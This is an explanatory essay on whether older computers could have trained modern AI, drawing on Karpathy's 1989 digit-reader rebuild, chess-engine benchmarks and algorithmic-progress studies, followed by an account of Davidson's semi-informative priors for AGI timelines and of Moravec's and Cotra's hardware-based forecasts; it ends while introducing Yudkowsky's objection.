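The core of a language model fits in 200 lines of code, so someone who knew the method in 1970 could have typed it into a PDP-10. Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far they would have got, and several people have run experiments on parts of the question.

Karpathy's recipe for training the smallest GPT-2 takes at most about 10²¹ operations. A computer doing a million operations a second would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years. A 2004 supercomputer doing ten trillion a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, which would have been extravagant but possible.

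The calculation leaves out memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores each parameter's value, how it should change, and a record of recent changes. The smallest GPT-2 therefore needs about two gigabytes, while a PDP-10 had little more than one megabyte. Japan's Earth Simulator, one of the fastest computers of 2004, had about ten terabytes, so memory would no longer have been a problem.

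The calculation also leaves out the supply of text. The network learned from about nine billion tokens. The Brown Corpus, the best-known computer collection of English from the 1960s, had about a million words. By 2004 the web had more than enough text.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes examined why matching the largest GPT-2 costs about $73 with *nanochat*, when OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. His rough guess is that this 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. *nanochat*'s three-hour run on eight chips takes at most about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the 2004 supercomputer could do in about 100 days. A 1-MIPS computer would still need almost three million years. Only a method that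 needed radically less computation, of the kind McCarthy believed in, would have made a difference in 1970, and these calculations can't rule out that such a method exists.

### A digit reader from 1989

Computers of the late 1980s could train small neural networks. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned by backpropagation from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Going through the images 23 times took three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 5% of 2,007 new digits.

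Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989, and his copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits. He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the earlier ones:

| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
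| Outputs treated as probabilities | 87 |
| Newer rule for updating the parameters | 72 |
| Training images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Some units switched off at random during training, and a simpler type of unit | 32 |

Thirty-three years of research therefore cut the errors by about 60% without new data or a larger network. The last version needed 80 passes through the images, which would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. More data also helped. With 50,000 images, the old methods made 54 mistakes and the new ones 24.

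After that Karpathy began to run out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer did worse than the 1989 design, and many later inventions matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had gone back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

The same figures suggest that a much older computer could have trained the original network. The Sun ran at about 10 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer would have taken about a month, and the network's 9,760 parameters would have fitted easily in its memory. When Lighthill judged in 1973 that machine recognition of handwriting was out of reach, some laboratories probably had a computer that could have learned to read digits. They lacked the design of the network, a good way to train it and a few thousand labelled images. This is good evidence that ideas were missing. However, finding a good design would have taken far longer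 than training it, because each trial would have needed about a month on a computer that dozens of people shared. LeCun's group could try a new design every few days.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because people can still run old programs and measure the results in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

A researcher who posts online as hippke tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 program without a neural network, while limiting how many positions it could examine. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that Stockfish would have reached Garry Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a good desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, some 44,000 times as fast. The comparison overstates the new software's advantage, because the test did not use a real 1994 computer and gave Stockfish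 a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any desktop computer had then. The new program's advantage also shrank on still slower machines, which can do little with any algorithm.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed experiments to distinguish better software from software that is only better suited to bigger computers, and offered prizes for running them. From hippke's results, he estimated that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computation as the winner. A team with modern hardware could have spent far less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware improved much more than software.

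If the target is the standard of play in 2015, the answer reverses. A program plays better when it examines more positions, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Houdini 3, a strong program from the early 2010s, gained about 300 points when it went from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move, but only 79 when it went from two million to four million. In 1995 programs were still gaining a lot from each doubling, so a faster computer could make up for poor software. To reach the 2015 standard, an old program would need many more doublings after the gains from each had become small.

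*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on a modern computer about 200 times as powerful as its original one. Rebel's estimated rating rose from 2415 to 2689. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 on comparable hardware, and Rebel drew 18 of their 1,911 games and won none. The faster computer closed only 23% of the gap between Rebel on its original hardware and Stockfish on modern hardware. For two versions of Stockfish eight years apart, faster hardware closed about half the gap.

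So hardware doesn't account for a fixed share of the progress. The factor of 50 is the relevant figure for running today's software on a 1995 computer. That gain is large, but it equals only about a decade of hardware progress. Stockfish 13 also contains a small neural network that its developers trained on modern computers, so part of its advantage came from modern hardware.

### Which improvements need large computers?

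Algorithms for language models seem to depend even more on scale. An earlier study estimated that progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the training compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they couldn't test, the total reduction was less than 100-fold.

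Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger networks. Before the transformer, language models often used the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text added a factor of 3.7, but it also made little difference in small networks.

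If the trend also holds for smaller amounts of compute, the transformer's advantage disappears at about 10¹³ FLOP, or four months of computing at 1 MIPS. This is a rough guess, because the trend may change outside the tested range. Epoch AI raises the same concern about the upward extrapolation, which covers about five powers of ten.

Some modern techniques would therefore have been much more useful than others in 1980. Better rules for updating parameters help at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tested. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) found that attention also helped small models, but that a newer way of marking each token's position, now standard in large models, did not.

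Patel and Han (2026) attribute more of the progress to data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained models using different combinations of designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newer designs 3.7-fold. Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible. Neither gain would have been easy to use in 1980, when there was no web text to filter and there were no very large training runs to stabilize.

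Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) report in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These declines are compatible with the finding about scale. Some small models learn from the output of larger ones, and the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted in the small one's total. Even the major developers' model that used the least compute needed about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take a 1-MIPS computer 80 million years.

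A better objection is that researchers invented methods for large computers because they had large computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers this as another possible explanation of Gundlach and colleagues' result. If so, people who had worked just as hard on learning for 1-MIPS machines might have found very different methods. AI researchers did spend thirty years on such machines, but most were not working on learning, so their record doesn't settle the question.

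### Neural networks on vintage machines

A few hobbyists have tried modern methods on real old computers. In *ATTN/11*, a programmer known as dbrll describes training a transformer with 1,216 parameters on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. The network learned to reverse a row of eight digits, a task in which each digit's destination depends only on its position. It reached perfect accuracy in five and a half minutes, and the program used 19 of the machine's 32 kilobytes of memory. Training took about three and a half minutes on a faster PDP-11 from 1979, according to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*.

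The first version would have needed about six and a half hours to train. To speed it up, dbrll chose a separate learning rate for each part of the network, replaced fractions with scaled whole numbers, looked up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them, and switched from Fortran to the machine's own low-level language. Together, these changes made training about 70 times faster on the same hardware. But the task is tiny, and the network can't reverse nine digits or write a sentence.

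An earlier program by dbrll, Xortran, learned a still simpler task on an IBM 1130, a computer from 1965. Given two inputs, it had to answer 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Minsky and Papert made this task famous in 1969 by proving that the simplest perceptrons could not do it. Backpropagation can train a network with an extra layer to do it. Computers that could have demonstrated this existed for about twenty years before researchers widely adopted backpropagation, after 1986.

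Large machines could have gone further. A Cray X-MP supercomputer of 1984 could sustain about 800 million operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ in six months. That is enough to train a network with ten million parameters on 200 million tokens. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed that networks of about this size can write coherent stories for small children. But their networks learned from stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so someone in 1984 would have had to find or commission many very simple stories.

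### Running, training and discovering

Running a finished network takes far less computation than training it. A network needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, and about six per parameter for each token it learns from. Training also covers trillions of tokens, whereas an answer may need only a few hundred. The table applies these rules to the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1, and adds two smaller jobs:

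| Job | Operations | At a million a second | At ten trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce one token with Llama 3.1 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 9 days | 0.08 seconds |
| Train Llama 3.1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 trillion years | 120,000 years |
| Match the largest GPT-2 by 2026 methods | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million years | 100 days |
| Repeat the experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 million years | 7 weeks |

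A supercomputer of 2004 could have run Llama 3.1 faster than most people read, if engineers had used the machine efficiently. The model's 810 gigabytes of parameters would have fit in the Earth Simulator's memory. But nobody could have produced those parameters then, even with a full understanding of the method.

The same difference appears on much smaller machines. FeedBagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* describes a network that produces about one token a minute on a home computer from 1982. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, a commenter pointed out that the Go program KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on one processor core without looking ahead. Earlier programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. In effect, KataGo's developers did most of the computation when they trained it.

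It is harder to estimate how much computation it takes to discover a method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models and added up the computation used in the papers that introduced them. The transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A team with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 could have developed about half of the innovations. These figures leave out failed experiments and the earlier research that gave people ideas to try, so discovery took more computation than they show. But researchers with less computing power would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

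A good idea can look worthless on a small computer, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it may even make a small network worse. Backpropagation would have passed a small test in 1965, because a network that learns a task that looks impossible is impressive at any size, but the transformer might well have failed one. If its advantage does disappear at around 10¹³ operations, a month of careful tests in 1975 would have shown it to be no better than a simpler network.

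## How much do the failures before 2000 tell a forecaster?

By 2000, researchers had been trying to build intelligent machines for 44 years. A forecaster can count each of those years as a failed attempt and estimate how much the failures should lower the chance of success in the next year. Davidson did this in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only whether anyone has built AGI and how much time, research and computing power people have put into trying. This person knows nothing about chess programs, expert systems or language models.

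### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that a sunrise has the same unknown chance every day, and that at first every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after N in a row is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Counting each sunrise as a success, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real days and taking the share of successes gives the same answer.

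The real record for AGI is 64 failures and no successes from 1956 to 2020. Adding the two imaginary trials makes it one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance over the 16 years to 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

This is too high, because Laplace's rule starts from a far too optimistic assumption, a 50% chance of success in the first year. Epoch AI points out that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Even Herbert Simon allowed twenty. The answer also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. If each month is a trial, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

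### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's basic idea but let the forecaster choose four things:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. The larger it is, the less each failure changes the estimate.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt. It can be a year, or a certain increase in research or computation.
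- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v). Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 1/100 chance of arriving in the first year, and a century then passes without it. With one virtual success, their estimate for the next year falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson found the last two changes unreasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a hundred failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time, so that many failures should lower the estimate noticeably but not drastically. He preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly used 1.

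With one virtual success, it is easy to work out the chance over several years. The chance that the next year fails is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n), and for the year after that both numbers go up by one. When one multiplies these fractions together, nearly everything cancels. Over m years this leaves:

Chance of success = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With f = 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years ahead, the chance is 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%. By the same formula, someone who chose f = 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years.

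### How hard did AGI look before anyone tried?

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input and is the hardest to choose. To estimate it, Davidson compared AGI with several other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific and engineering fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Such a list leaves out the fields that failed, so his conservative estimate from it was 1/300 and his optimistic one 1/50. He got about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures, which is roughly the chance that an open one is settled in a given year. Because inventions that transform work and society are rare, he thought the probability should stay below about 1/130.

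Davidson considered all of these arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

He also had a good reason to reject much higher first-trial probabilities: they would make 64 years of failure implausibly strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1/20 chance that it would be built in the first year. By 2020, the failures would have raised the forecaster's probability that AGI was impossible to 52%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it would have risen to 67%.

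### Starting the count in 1956 or 2000

Davidson offered 2000 as an alternative to 1956 because computing power comparable to a brain's, in operations per second, first became affordable around then. A forecaster who accepts the hardware view would therefore count 20 failures by 2020 instead of 64. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 20 + 15), or 4.8%.

The table gives the results for other choices. Davidson included 1650 because philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around then. The last column sets the number of failures in the formula to zero.

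| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | No failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

At Davidson's central value of f = 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 hardly matters. Someone who began with that value would have expected only a 13% chance of success by 2000, so 44 failures were not very surprising. With f = 1/50, the expected chance would have been 47%, so the failures are substantial evidence and whether to count them makes a large difference.

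The failures before 2000 therefore matter most to people who were optimistic to begin with. A pessimist with f = 1/1,000 can't use them to justify a forecast of 1.5%, because the forecast would be 1.6% without any failures. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 was relying mostly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, which they could have held before AI research began.

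One could start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. The chance by 2036 would then be below 0.25% whatever the first-trial probability, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson tried weighting the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then counted as about 140 to 220 modern years, and with f = 1/300 the forecast was about 3%.

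### Counting research or computation instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson tried two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. The other is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, start in 2000 |
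|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These figures are chances of AGI by 2036. They are higher in the lower rows because Davidson expected research and computation to keep growing quickly, which would mean many trials in the years up to 2036.

The start date also matters more when Davidson counts increases in computation instead of calendar years, because the forecast then depends more on whether the failures count. On his figures, the price of computation fell by 11 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million. Together these raised the largest system's computation by nearly 18 powers of ten, or about 4,100 increases of 1%. In one of his central versions, 1/f is roughly 6,300, so the 4,100 failures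 add almost two-thirds to it. When he counts calendar years, 1/f is 300, and the 64 failures add only about a fifth.

Two of his versions show how strong the effect can be. In the first, the chance of AGI reaches 50% by the time someone trains a system with as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years, which he put at 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting from 1956, this gives a 12% chance by 2036. In the second, the chance reaches 50% only at 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. The count starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's computation, because he assumed that AGI was impossible with less. This gives a 17% chance by 2036.

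The second version requires a hundred million billion times as much computation for an even chance, yet it gives the higher forecast. The largest system of 2020, GPT-3, had used only about 300 times the starting amount, so fewer than 600 trials count as failures. The forecast is higher partly because Davidson's model gives trials just after the start the highest chance of success. The chance falls from then on, so a recent start date puts the years up to 2036 close to the peak. Someone could believe that AGI became possible at 10²¹ FLOP without believing that the first attempts above that level were the most promising.

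### The forecast of 2021

Davidson's forecast, published in March 2021, gave a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. For the central estimate, he gave equal initial weight to the three definitions of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He put 85% of the weight on a start in 1956 and 15% on a late start. He then reduced the weight of each version according to how strongly it had implied that AGI would exist by 2020.

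The 1% estimate sets f = 1/1,000, uses only the early start date and leaves out trials based on computation. The 18% estimate sets f = 1/100 and puts 80% of the weight on the late start date. The choice of start date helps widen the range, but other inputs differ too.

For later dates, Karnofsky quotes Davidson's central estimates of 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These are lower than other forecasts from the same organisation. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Ajeya Cotra's report, which used comparisons with the brain, had a median of about 30 years. Karnofsky thought AGI considerably more likely than Davidson's figures imply. He used them mainly to argue that a few decades of failure are little reason to rule out success in the next few decades.

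Davidson meant the forecast as a starting point to combine with other evidence. The person in isolation would count 2012 and 2020 as ordinary years of failure, even though the Toronto image network appeared in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020. The method also gave AGI too high a chance of arriving in the next few years, since anyone in 2021 could see that existing systems were some way from it. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

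### An illustration with three hypotheses

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one start date. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers, of what happens when someone takes both dates seriously. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster considers three hypotheses equally likely:

1. AGI is easy on any computer, with a 3% chance each year from 1956.
2. AGI is impossible until 2000 because the machines are too small, and then has a 3% chance each year.
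3. AGI is very hard, with a 0.1% chance each year from 1956.

By the start of 2000 there had been 44 failures. To update, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the chance of this record if that hypothesis is true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Weight in 1956 | Chance of 44 failures | Weight in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy on any computer | 33% | 26% | 12% |
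| Possible only from 2000 | 33% | 100% | 45% |
| Very hard | 33% | 96% | 43% |

The chance of AGI in 2000 is then 12% of 3%, plus 45% of 3%, plus 43% of 0.1%, or about 1.75%. If the forecaster had never considered the second hypothesis, the other two would have probabilities of about 21% and 79%, and the chance of AGI would be only about 0.7%.

Without the second hypothesis, the 44 failures cut the yearly chance of AGI by more than half from its 1956 level of 1.55%. If the second hypothesis is included, the yearly chance starts at 1% in 1956 and is higher by 2000, despite the failures. The failures count heavily against the idea that AGI is easy on any machine, but they can't count against the second hypothesis, under which they were certain.

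That protection ends in 2000. After another twenty failures, the three hypotheses have probabilities of about 9%, 33% and 58%, and the yearly chance of success has fallen to 1.3%.

The result depends on the probability the forecaster first gave the second hypothesis. If it started at 10% and the other two shared the rest equally, the chance in 2000 would be about 1.1%. The failures before 2000 don't show whether it should have started at 10% or 33%, because they raise its probability relative to the other two in either case. Comparisons of old and new methods on small machines are better evidence. LeCun's digit reader would have run on a computer of the early 1970s, which is slight evidence against the second hypothesis. The enormous amount of computation used for language models is evidence for it.

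### Nobody could have built AGI in 1957

Davidson's basic model assumes that somebody could develop AGI in any year, with the highest chance in the first. This is plainly unrealistic, because researchers in 1957 lacked almost everything they would have needed, and luck could not have made up for it.

One of Davidson's replies is that a forecaster can start the count later, for example in 1966, if the first ten years were hopeless. This is rather crude, as he admits, because the chance would not jump suddenly from zero. His better reply is to model AGI as requiring several separate goals, such as good vision, language and planning. Each goal has its own first-trial probability, and AGI arrives when people have reached them all.

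Suppose two goals each have a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of reaching one of them within a century is about 50%, so the chance of reaching both is about 25%, the same as for a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300. But success is less likely in the early decades than with the single goal, because people need time to reach both. The chance of AGI by 2000 is 9.5% instead of 13%, so its absence is even less surprising. The chance by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for the single goal. With a hundred goals, it is 6.9%.

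Adding goals raises the forecast because Davidson kept the chance of success within the first century at 25% and only moved it from earlier years to later ones. Someone who had not already allowed for the number of goals when choosing f should lower f first.

He also assumed nothing about how many goals remained in 2020, except that there was at least one. A forecaster who knows that several remain gets much lower probabilities. In another calculation, Davidson gave each remaining goal a first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumed that people had been failing at it since 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 20% with one goal left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three.

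These low figures depend on the goals being completely independent, so that reaching 997 of 1,000 would not change the odds of reaching the last three. A sensible forecaster who saw those 997 successes would expect the last three to be manageable too. The true answer probably lies between the two calculations, because a method that works for language often also helps with vision or planning.

### Were the early years wasted?

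Researchers before 2000 produced backpropagation and tried out the neural networks that later systems grew from. A forecaster who picks a late start date treats this work as if it hardly mattered. But if AGI requires such steps in a certain order, the early years were necessary preparation rather than failed attempts at AGI, and researchers starting in 2000 with no earlier research would have had to do that work then.

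Davidson simulated a version in which people must complete the steps one after another. With ten steps, the yearly chance of finishing starts low and overtakes the basic model's after about fifty years, or in about 2006. From then on, the two models' yearly chances differ by no more than a factor of about two. This answers the objection fairly well for forecasting purposes. The early failures carry little weight, as they do with a late start date, but here it is because nobody should have expected to finish so soon.

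However, the simulation again does not determine how many steps remain. Davidson also acknowledged that none of his models treats the growing number of researchers as evidence that earlier work went well, although people rarely invest much money and talent in a field that is making no progress.

### Could someone choose the date to suit the conclusion?

Someone who wants to forecast that AGI will arrive soon can discard the first 44 failures by declaring that serious attempts began in 2000. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2040, the same person could move the start date again. They have a wide range of dates to choose from, because computers reached brain scale in 1996 by the lowest estimate of the brain's speed, but only in the early 2020s by training compute.

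Davidson guards against this mainly by giving weight to both dates. The choice of date also changes the forecast by less than one percentage point if he uses his central first-trial probability and counts each year as a trial. A forecaster who combines a high first-trial probability with a late start is less protected, because they keep the optimism of 1956 while ignoring the earlier failures that count against it.

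Shannon had pointed out by 1963 how far simulated networks fell short of the brain, and Moravec was blaming weak computers in the 1970s, so the hardware hypothesis was at least not invented after the failures to excuse them. A forecaster who uses a late start date should still say what would count against it. For example, with f = 1/50 and a start in 2000, the yearly chance of AGI should fall to 1/100 if there is still no AGI by 2050.

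### What the academic reviewers said

Three sets of academic reviewers read the report before publication. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) that the key assumptions were hard to find because they were scattered through the paper. He also feared that the model left out too many important details. If the true chances rise to a peak some decades after the start and then fall, while the model's chances fall steadily from the first year, the model will be most wrong about the earliest dates. Hanson would therefore have trusted the model's date for a 50% chance of AGI more than its small probabilities, such as 8% by 2036.

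Davidson argued that other reasonable models would change the result by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same beliefs about how hard AGI is and how much the failures matter. His versions with several goals support this, but he tested only a few alternatives and called the argument inconclusive.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that the draft's final figure, 7.3%, was too precise when the question was vague and so many of the inputs were matters of judgement. They thought a wider range was appropriate, or perhaps no exact probability at all. The published report rounds its main estimate to 8%.

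The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when people would develop AGI, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He thought it paid too little attention to how the chances change over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster has to recalculate the chances after each one, and a government hostile to AI research could change them too. He also disliked combining several forecasts into a single probability, because this hides how uncertain the forecaster is.

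Davidson answered with an example in which four of five equally credible forecasts put AGI far away and one puts it near. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, and not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so a person who combines the forecasts won't invest. But a person who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will invest, because failing to invest when AGI is near loses 2, while investing when it is far loses only 1. People who disagree about whether to count the failures before 2000 could similarly keep both of their forecasts and ask which mistake would be worse.

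## Can the arrival of brain-scale hardware date the arrival of AI?

Hans Moravec thought the arrival of brain-scale hardware could roughly date the arrival of AI. If weak computers had held AI back, a forecaster could estimate the brain's computing power, project the falling price of computation to find when a cheap machine would match it, and expect intelligent machines soon afterwards. Moravec made such forecasts in 1988 and 1998, though later writers disagree about what he predicted.

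### What Moravec predicted

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He also expected human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028, though readers dispute whether he meant a machine's power or its intelligence. A clearer passage describes robots working alongside people in half a century, reasoning much better than we do and seeing and moving about as well.

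In 1998 Moravec forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his new estimate of the brain's computing power, before 2030. He thought supercomputers would pass that figure within about ten years, but that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheap computers. His *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities.

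So 2010 was Moravec's date for the supercomputer, not for human-level AI, although a well-known dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky has a fictional Moravec predict human-level AI for that year. But Moravec's own dates for intelligent machines were never much later than his dates for cheap hardware, so he did base his timetable on hardware.

His reason was that computers had so far gained abilities as their power grew. A 1-MIPS computer could follow a white line in live video, 10 MIPS could follow a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs for reading print used hand-coded rules at 10 MIPS and could learn unusual typefaces above 100 MIPS. These examples are fair evidence about perception, but they don't show that reasoning or common sense would follow the same schedule.

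The hardware forecasts turned out well for processing speed, but memory fell far behind. In 2004, Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, for about $6 million. In 2025, Nvidia began selling a graphics card rated at about 105 trillion FLOP/s for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Its speed matches Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain, but only for work that can be split into thousands of similar pieces. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of what Moravec thought a brain's connections store.

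His forecasts for robots were less accurate. He had expected that by 2010 there would be robots the size of a person, with abilities like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners by then, but no robot that could do all four jobs.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed forecast of this kind for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. While Moravec had estimated when a computer could run something like a brain, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

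She had no direct way to estimate the training compute, so she took several figures from biology, which she called anchors. Two of them are simple multiplications:

- **Lifetime.** A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this figure because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than living ones.
- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them in tiny worms, might perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over about a billion years, this comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

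The neural network anchor takes more steps. It assumes that the finished network does about as much computation each second as a brain, with some allowance for inefficiency. The number of examples a network of that size must learn from is then estimated from trends in smaller networks. Multiplying these two figures by the length of each example gives the computation needed for training. That length depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

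The compute needed for training depends heavily on the length of each example. Suppose the network uses roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training then takes 10³⁰ FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasts a day, or about 10⁵ seconds.

The genome anchor uses the same method, but gives the network only about 750 million parameters, roughly the number of bytes in the human genome. It needs far fewer training examples, but each lasts weeks to years, because evolution tests a genome over an animal's whole life.

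Cotra then gave each possibility a weight:

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, examples of hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| None of these is enough | 10% |

To turn these figures into dates, she assumed that computation would become cheaper, that companies would spend more on it, and that better algorithms would need fewer operations for the same result. Forecasters call the combined result effective compute, and her assumptions imply that it would grow about 2.4-fold a year. The middle of her range was roughly a trillion times the largest training run of 2020. Growth at that rate would take 32 years to reach it, which gives 2052.

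This simplifies her calculation, in which growth rates changed over time, but her median was also 2052. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The dialogue with the fictional Moravec comes from Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which criticises the whole approach. Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

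1. The computing power available over time, which people can measure and extrapolate.
2. The growth of knowledge about algorithms and thinking, which is much harder to measure.
3. The amount of computing power that AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.
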